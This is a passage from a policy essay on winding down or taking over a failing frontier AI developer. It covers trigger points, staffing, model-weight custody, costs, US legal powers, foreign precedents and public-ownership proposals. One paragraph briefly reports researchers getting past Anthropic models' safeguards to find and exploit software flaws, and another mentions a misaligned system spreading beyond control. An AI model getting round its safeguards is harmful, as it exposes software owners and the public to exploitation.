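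*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms sort their AI systems by how critical each one is and how easily they could replace it. It also distinguishes real fallbacks from fictional ones. A hospital's fallback is fictional if the hospital has named a second supplier but never tested its software on that supplier's model. Regulators could collect such records from hospitals, banks and utilities and group them by developer. If enough of these institutions could not replace a developer within, say, 30 days, regulators could require that developer to plan for its own orderly failure.

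*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests bank-style obligations that grow with an AI company's importance. Mehta proposes a specific version of this idea, a category of "systemically important AI institutions" based on a laboratory's capabilities, concentration of computing power and links to other firms. The designation would apply to the whole laboratory rather than a single model, and major computing providers would also face the strictest standards.

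Mehta adapts living wills into plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. Writing them would reveal dependencies, such as an internal tool that a laboratory's security team cannot work without. The plans are meant for a dangerous model at a solvent company, so they don't cover who would pay the staff if the company ran out of money. But insolvency plans need the same list of dependencies, so one document could serve both purposes.

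Mehta acknowledges several places where the comparison with banking fails. Nobody can audit an AI system's capabilities as accountants audit a balance sheet. Capabilities can also change within weeks, while credit cycles take years. Banking has a lender of last resort, but no equivalent could stop a misaligned system that had already spread. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot because the American agencies Mehta would put in charge have no power to demand reports. Its ratios and tiers might give false assurance. Mehta also warns that a government could abuse the reporting system to spy on developers or coerce them.

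One of these limits has eased slightly. Mehta writes that no market continuously reprices a laboratory's risk, but investors have traded Anthropic's shares since November. The share price could be an early sign of financial trouble, but it is unlikely to show that a model is unsafe.

### What the plan would contain

The plan needs a trigger that leaves time to act. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, or about $3.3 billion a month. At that rate, the plan could require the company to alert the authority when it has nine months of cash left ($30 billion), open its records to possible buyers at six months ($20 billion), and hand over control of the essential service at three months ($10 billion). Credit lines that lenders could withdraw should not count as cash. The early alerts would have to be confidential, because news of one could scare off investors who might have saved the company.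 A listed company may have to disclose them anyway.

Once the trigger is reached, the developer would give users time to download their data, then stop free chat, image generation and other uses that people can replace in a day. That would make more chips available to customers on the essential list. The developer would need computing contracts that an administrator could take over at the same price for at least 90 days. A developer that prepaid a neocloud might become one of its creditors if the neocloud went bankrupt, so keeping the money in a separate account and paying the supplier each week would be safer than making one large payment.

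Custody of the model weights should include everything else needed to run the model safely. Without the software that filters dangerous requests and monitors for misuse, the administrator would have a working model with weaker safeguards. An outside custodian could hold one sealed copy of the whole system and restart it on other computers twice a year to confirm that it works. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so the plan should allow only this one.

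Some staff would have to stay. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so ten security and monitoring posts would need about 50. The developer could promise these people bonuses payable on the 90th day, in cash rather than shares, which might be worthless by then. It would name them in advance and tell them about the bonus, because someone who first hears of it on the day of the collapse may already have accepted another job.

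Moving the customers may take longer than any of this. Suppose the failed developer handles 30% of the industry's computing for customers and its rivals have spare capacity for another 10% of the total. The rivals could take on only a third of its work unless they also took over its data centres. The plan should therefore match groups of customers to the computers that serve them, so that a buyer can take both. Customers on the essential list should test a second model every year, with the developer's help.

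An unfinished training run can set creditors' interests against safety. Suppose a half-trained model would sell for $500 million now, or for $3 billion after another $1 billion of training. Finishing the run would bring creditors $1.5 billion more, but the skeleton staff could not properly test a more capable model. The safer rule is to pause every large run at the three-month trigger and guard the saved version like any finished model. A buyer could resume the run after convincing the authority that it had the staff to test the finished model and keep it secure.

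Some models should not go to any buyer. The developer and the authority could keep a list of models whose misuse would be especially dangerous, including unreleased ones, and agree whether to delete each or keep a sealed copy for research. Deletion is hard to verify, because copies may survive in backups or with licensed partners. If a listed model would have sold for $5 billion, creditors lose that sum and may sue for compensation. Lenders who knew about the list when they made their loans would have a weaker complaint, which is a good reason to publish the rule even if the list stays secret.

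### What 90 days would cost

Suppose a developer has sales of $100 million a day and spends $40 million a day on computing to serve its customers. After it drops inessential uses, it still needs 60% of that computing, which costs $24 million a day. It keeps 1,500 people to run the service, at $1 million each a year including bonuses, and 400 for safety and security, at $1.5 million each. The other figures in the table are rough allowances.

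| Cost over 90 days | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for essential customers | $2.16 billion |
| Staff who run the service | $0.37 billion |
| Safety and security staff | $0.15 billion |
| Custody and retirement of model weights | $0.05 billion |
| Help for customers who are moving | $0.15 billion |
| Administrators, lawyers and insurance | $0.20 billion |
| Margin for error (30%) | $0.92 billion |
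| Total | $4.0 billion |

Computing makes up 70% of the cost before the margin, so its price matters most. If the administrator had to rent chips at short notice for twice as much, the total would rise to $6.8 billion. If the transfer took 180 days, the total would be about $7.7 billion even at the contract price, and Bulb's administration lasted more than twice that long. Customer payments would offset part of the cost. If essential customers had been paying $60 million a day and half of that continued, the administrator would receive $2.7 billion over 90 days. A cautious authority would not count on this money, because customers who are leaving may delay their last payments.

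OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, and a company burning cash at that rate goes through $11 billion in 90 days. Even the higher totals are below that. The plan costs less because it ends work on the next model and protects only what others depend on.

### Who would pay, and what designation would signal

The developer should pay in advance, since it will have no money later. The reserve would need to sit in a trust outside the developer's control, or lenders could claim it in bankruptcy. American nuclear operators already set aside money this way to dismantle their reactors. If the developer in the example raised $4 billion from investors who want a 12% return and kept it in government bonds paying 4%, the reserve would cost it $320 million a year, or about 0.9% of its sales. A growing company could afford that, but the rule would be hard to impose on one already short of cash, so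 it would have to take effect early.

An industry fund could spread the cost, as Britain did with its failed energy suppliers through all households' bills, but AI has only a handful of large developers to share it. If one of five failed, each survivor would owe $1 billion in the example, and in a general crash the survivors might be struggling too. Careful developers would also be paying for reckless ones. A fund makes more sense as cover for costs beyond the first 90 days, with higher charges for developers that hold smaller reserves or have failed a drill.

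If the government has to lend beyond that, the loan should pay only for the essential service and rank ahead of the developer's older debts. Buying the developer's shares instead would move the government towards permanent ownership.

Lenders might still read designation as a promise of rescue, but the evidence from banks is somewhat reassuring. If lenders had read living wills that way, the covered banks' funding costs should have fallen, but they rose, most of all at the most important banks. Some firms also fought to avoid the label. The insurer MetLife sued to overturn its designation as systemically important and won in 2016, and GE Capital sold most of its business and lost the label the same year. Both evidently thought the burden of the extra rules outweighed the benefit of any implied rescue.

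However, investors already expected the government to rescue large banks, so designation could do little to raise that expectation, and a plan could lower it. Investors in AI companies seem not to expect rescues, judging by the high interest rates that CoreWeave's lenders demand. Designating OpenAI as critical could raise their hopes of one, especially if the accompanying plan is unfunded.

A regulator could reduce this danger by designating services instead of companies and applying the same published test to every developer. It could also delay any designation until the developer had filled its reserve and passed a first drill. Lenders would then learn at the same time that the service was important and that it could continue without them.

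## Legal powers, forms and results of government takeover

A plan to hand a failing developer's essential service to a public authority works only if the authority has the legal power to take it. The US government can already block a developer's sales, put its own orders ahead of other customers', and buy assets from willing sellers. But no current law lets it take over a developer just because the company is running out of money. The public wind-down procedure that Congress created in 2010 for large failing firms covers only financial companies, so covering AI developers would require a new law.

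### Powers under existing law

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains what the act would allow. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' for a product the company already sells, as it regularly does with other suppliers. Its power to make a company accept new kinds of contract, or to ration the company's services, is largely untested. By default, regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so an order to retrain a model without its safeguards would be much easier to challenge than an order for ordinary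 access.

A priority order works only if the company can still do the work. It would bring a developer one more paying customer, which would hardly help if the developer were burning $40 billion a year. Officials might achieve more by ordering the developer's suppliers to keep serving it. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* mentions a precedent from 2001, when the Clinton administration used the DPA to make gas companies keep selling to PG&E, a Californian utility, for a few weeks. The gas companies had wanted to stop because they doubted that PG&E could pay. PG&E still went bankrupt that April, but homes had gas in the meantime. A similar order might keep a cloud company serving a developer while officials looked for a buyer.

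Most of the DPA's powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. The latest extension, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date from 30 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the extension became law in early September as part of a stopgap funding measure. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years. Congress has renewed the DPA more than 50 times, but a developer could still fail during a lapse like the one Taxpayers for Common Sense notes in October and November 2025.

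The DPA does not mention buying shares, but the Pentagon has bought them, including a 15% stake in the rare-earths miner MP Materials for $400 million. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, finds that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for the power to make them and did not get it. The DPA also requires Congress to approve spending above $50 million unless the president waives the rule, and nobody has disclosed a waiver. A company that wants the money has no reason to sue, and courts rarely let anyone else do so. A developer short of cash might therefore accept a public investment of doubtful legality without anyone stopping it. Press thinks a company could sue if it were competing for Pentagon contracts against a rival that the Pentagon partly owned. The Senate's annual defence bill would create a clear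 power to buy shares and limit the amounts and industries.

Emergency economic powers are less useful. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Foreign investors own part of OpenAI, so the president might be able to freeze their shares. But freezing shares does not transfer them to the government, and the law allows confiscation only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. The Supreme Court recently struck down most of the tariffs President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Rozenshtein treats the ruling as a sign that judges distrust sweeping claims based on vague laws.

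The government can also bid for a developer's assets in bankruptcy like any other buyer, provided Congress has supplied the money. If it had already lent to the company, it would have an advantage because it could bid those loans instead of new cash. The Treasury did this with General Motors in 2009 and ended up with about 61% of the new company. If the government had lent a failed AI developer $10 billion during the bankruptcy, it could offer to cancel that debt in return for the model weights and computing contracts. Buying assets in bankruptcy is probably the safest legal route to public ownership, because a court approves the sale and the old debts stay with the bankrupt company.

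### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, in *Youngstown*, because no law authorised the seizure and Congress had earlier rejected giving presidents such a power. A president who seized an AI developer today would face the same objection. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, as Press recounts.

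The Military Selective Service Act still gives the president a narrower power to take over a company's plant, with fair compensation, if the company refuses to fill a defence order. Lawyers could dispute whether a data centre or an AI laboratory counts as a plant. An insolvent developer would probably welcome a defence order, so the power is unlikely to apply.

Congress could pass a law allowing a takeover, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay for what it took, usually at fair market value. Suppose a developer owes $135 billion and its business is worth $60 billion. Its shares are worth nothing, so taking them might cost nothing, but the government would then own a company with $75 billion more debt than assets. If the government instead took the business without the debts, it would owe $60 billion, which would go to the creditors.

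Owners would dispute the valuation, and the AIG case suggests how a court might respond. The Federal Reserve demanded nearly 80% of the insurer in return for a 2008 loan, and shareholders sued for about $40 billion. In 2015 a trial judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their stock would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later rejected the claim on other grounds. An AI developer's shareholders would have a better argument if private investors had offered money shortly before the seizure.

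The model weights are probably property too, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. xAI invoked this principle against a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general descriptions threatened any secret. A developer would have a far stronger claim to compensation if the government took a complete copy of its weights.

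### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The government can control a developer without owning any of it. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing a licence rule for foreign users, which led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, Mythos and Fable. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

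According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company prompted the letter by telling officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

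The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls both uses new. The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and three of its published opinions said that using software remotely was not an export. It also turned a rule about particular countries into a worldwide ban. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but on 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether.

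The order took effect within hours, and the government paid no compensation. But it could only stop Anthropic from offering its models. If Anthropic had been insolvent, the government could have used the same power to keep the company's weights from a foreign buyer, but not to pay for the computers or keep engineers at work, which are the things a failing developer would need most.

The government has kept some control since then. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's "voluntary" framework for new models, which officials finished in August but did not publish, is voluntary only in name. In June, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If officials can influence a healthy company's releases this much, they have less reason to buy a failing one just to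 control what it releases.

### Three takeovers elsewhere

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about half of American home loans when the government took control of them in September 2008. Gazprom Germania owned Germany's largest gas storage facility. In spring 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, its Russian parent tried to transfer the company to an obscure new owner, which ordered its liquidation. In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was losing money and had stopped buying enough raw materials for Britain's last two blast furnaces. Blast furnaces can be very hard to restart once they cool, so Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day.

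| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Gazprom Germania | British Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law passed about five weeks before, in July 2008 | Existing foreign-trade law, then a new energy law | An Act passed in one day |
| What the state took | Control of management, and a right to 79.9% of the ordinary shares | Control in April 2022, then ownership that November | Power to direct the company and run its plant, without ownership |
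| What owners received | They kept shares that carried no control and paid no dividends | The state reduced Gazprom's shares to zero | Jingye kept its shares, and ministers could set up a compensation scheme |
| Public money | $191 billion paid in, about $301 billion paid back | Credit of up to €13.8 billion, of which €6.3 billion became capital | More than £200 million by late 2025 |
| Exit | None in 18 years | European Union terms require Germany to sell most of its stake by the end of 2028 | The Act has no expiry date |

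The American takeover made money for taxpayers but still has no clear end. In 2012 the Treasury changed its terms to take nearly all of the two companies' profits, so they could not build up the capital they needed to leave public control. The Supreme Court rejected most of the shareholders' challenge in 2021. The government has since let the companies keep their earnings, and in 2025 officials discussed selling shares to the public, but by then the Treasury's claim on the companies had grown to more than $340 billion. To sell shares, the government would have to decide how much of that claim to give up.

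Germany's takeover of Gazprom Germania became more expensive after Russia responded in May 2022 by banning Russian companies from supplying it. The company then had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. The German government renamed it SEFE and still owned it in 2025. A nationalised AI developer could also lose business if the takeover made foreign customers stop trusting it.

The British government ran British Steel under the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 while Jingye remained the legal owner, and this arrangement was still in place at the end of 2025. The Act passed quickly partly because it left the hard decisions about price and ownership for later. Managers who disobey the government's directions can go to prison for up to two years.

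All three governments acted to protect a service that others could not quickly replace. Unlike the blast furnaces, an AI developer's computers can stop and restart without damage, and its weights survive as long as someone keeps a copy. But money may not be enough to reassemble its research team once the staff have dispersed.

The cases also suggest that new legislation need not take long, but a developer might fail while Congress is deadlocked. Germany could act at once because it already had a law that applied, and American officials took over the mortgage companies only weeks after Congress gave them the power. If Congress wants temporary control to be an option, it would be safer to pass the law beforehand, with rules on compensation and exit, which legislators in a hurry are likely to leave out.

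### Proposals for public ownership

Schneier and Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories and a public computing utility if the companies fail. Localities or regions would own the utility. The laboratories would train on properly licensed data, refuse advertising and limit training runs according to their public benefit. They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do this work.

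Funding a public frontier laboratory would be a problem. Schneier and Sanders suggest that frontier AI could fit within the roughly $200 billion that Congress spends each year on research and development. OpenAI alone expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than a fifth of that sum. A public laboratory could spend much less by training fewer models, but it might then no longer be at the frontier.

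The essay's economic argument also weakens its case for buying the companies. It describes leading models as near-commodities, with free alternatives only a few months behind. If so, a government could provide a public chatbot by running a free model on rented computers. The better reason to buy a failed developer would be to secure dangerous weights or keep a research team together, and neither requires the government to take on the whole business.

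Ramzanali also plans for a crash, but wants the government to buy data centres rather than developers. Neoclouds and the vehicles that own data centres may go bankrupt and sell their buildings and chips cheaply. Federal laboratories and state computing centres could buy some of these to create a public cloud, perhaps by expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Ramzanali opposes bailouts and warns public bidders not to push up prices. A government that paid $6 billion for a site worth $4 billion would be giving $2 billion to the failed company's lenders. The public would also have to pay for electricity and replacement chips, so a cheap data centre would be a good purchase only if researchers needed it.

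Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public a stake in AI companies while they are still valuable. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to a public fund, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The president would nominate seven people, from a list supplied by Congress, to a commission that would vote the shares. The commission's representatives on company boards would have to promote public safety and workers' welfare even when this reduced profits.

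The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would initially give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the companies would not earn enough to pay this. Half of Anthropic is worth about $700 billion, and 5% of that is $35 billion a year, far more than Anthropic has ever made in profit. The fund would probably have to sell shares, which would lower the share price and reduce the public's voting power.

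The bill does not provide for companies in financial distress, and it forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. If share prices fell, the public would bear half of the loss because it would own half of each company, though it would have paid nothing for its shares. People who had come to rely on the yearly payment would also lose income. The bill's summary is therefore only partly right that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it in June, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

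The Trump administration has discussed a gentler version, in which companies would donate shares to a public fund. Quartz reports that Sam Altman suggested the idea to officials in 2025. In June 2026 Lutnick favoured a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or whether it would vote its shares. These talks are also about sharing profits, but a government that held shares in OpenAI would lose the value of those shares if the company failed.

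### Objections to public ownership

Many of a developer's best people might leave after a takeover. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who worked at a frontier laboratory, assumes that a determined government could change the law to take one over, and argues that these laboratories are much harder to run by command than steel foundries. Schneier and Sanders's proposal to align pay with the civil service would make the problem worse, because most civil service salaries are capped just below $200,000 and private laboratories pay some researchers many times that.

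Governments can find ways to pay more than civil-service salaries. Private contractors run most of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, so civil-service pay scales don't apply to the staff. A crash that ruined one developer might also leave its rivals with less money to hire. A government that wanted only to keep a service running and guard the weights would need a few thousand people at most, and could retain them with cash bonuses. The objection is much stronger against a public laboratory meant to compete with Google for the next breakthrough.

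Political abuse is a more serious danger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June order amounted to arbitrary licensing after the fact. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Officials had a plausible security reason for the order, so a political motive is hard to prove. But the episode shows that private ownership gives a company limited protection from political pressure.

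Public ownership would remove some of the remaining protection. If the government ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude for mass surveillance, the company could go to court, and Rozenshtein thinks it might argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. A government that owned Anthropic could appoint managers who agreed to do it. It could also change how a widely used chatbot answers questions about elections, and outsiders might struggle to notice.

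Senator Sanders's commission is meant to address this danger by requiring Senate approval and allowing no more than four members from one party. Such rules help only if the president cannot dismiss members who disagree, and President Trump has removed members of several commissions that Congress meant to be independent. A safer design would limit what any owner could do. For example, the law could require the owner to publish the instructions given to a public chatbot, let outside researchers test it for political bias, and bar other agencies from obtaining users' conversations without a warrant.

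A government may also regulate a company more leniently if it owns part or all of it. Senator Warren fears that a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would give officials a reason both to rescue the company and to regulate it gently, according to Quartz. If a public fund owned half of a $1.4 trillion developer, a safety rule that reduced the developer's value by 10% would cost the fund $70 billion. In a 2016 study of power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned facilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised.

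Publicly owned utilities have public purposes, but that did not make them more law-abiding. A public owner can choose safety over profit, and Senator Sanders's bill would require its board representatives to do so, but separating the owner from the regulator would help more. The agency that tests models should not report to the department that holds the shares, and it should publish its findings so that officials cannot quietly ignore them.

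Ending a takeover may be the hardest part to get right. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac remained under government control partly because they were profitable and nobody could agree on how to release them. Germany has a deadline for its exit because the European Union required one as a condition of approving the aid, but no outside body could impose one on the United States. Congress could write an end date into the law, though a later Congress could extend it.

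Officials could not wait as they did with the mortgage companies, because an AI developer's models could lose value quickly. If its best model loses half its value every six months, a model worth $10 billion at the takeover would be worth $2.5 billion a year later. The government would have to sell quickly, close the business after moving its customers, or pay for new models. Paying for new models would start to turn temporary control into permanent ownership. A law could force officials to choose by forbidding new large training runs under temporary control. Officials who wanted to stay in the AI business would then have to ask Congress openly for permission.

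### Public control and the race between states

Schneier and Sanders hope that public ownership would replace the companies' rival training runs with scientific cooperation. That could happen if the government took over every leading American developer, since a single owner would have no reason to run competing projects. Nationalising only the developers that failed would leave Google and any other survivors in private hands. The public laboratory might then compete with them without any risk of bankruptcy.

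Even if the US government took full control of American AI developers, the race might continue between countries. The American and Soviet nuclear weapons programmes belonged to governments from the start, and they competed for decades. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that recent American limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese rivals, and officials running a state-owned laboratory would hear that argument whenever they considered slowing down. China might also treat an American state laboratory as a military project and spend more on its own AI development. In the earlier race example, a stronger Chinese developer cancelled out the safety gained by removing the second American developer.

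Quartz notes that allies could also question whether a partly state-owned OpenAI was really independent of the US government, as the United States did with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and Beijing. Some allies already lost access to Anthropic's models without warning in June. Allies would have more reason to build their own models, which would add competitors.

The best argument for government ownership is that it would help states agree to limit AI training, but regulation could do this too. The United States and the Soviet Union were eventually able to limit their nuclear weapons by treaty and inspect each other's sites because each government controlled its own weapons. A government that controlled its AI developers could likewise promise China that none of them would train beyond an agreed limit. A law that capped training runs and gave inspectors access to data centres would provide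 this control over private and public developers alike, and would avoid most of the problems of ownership.
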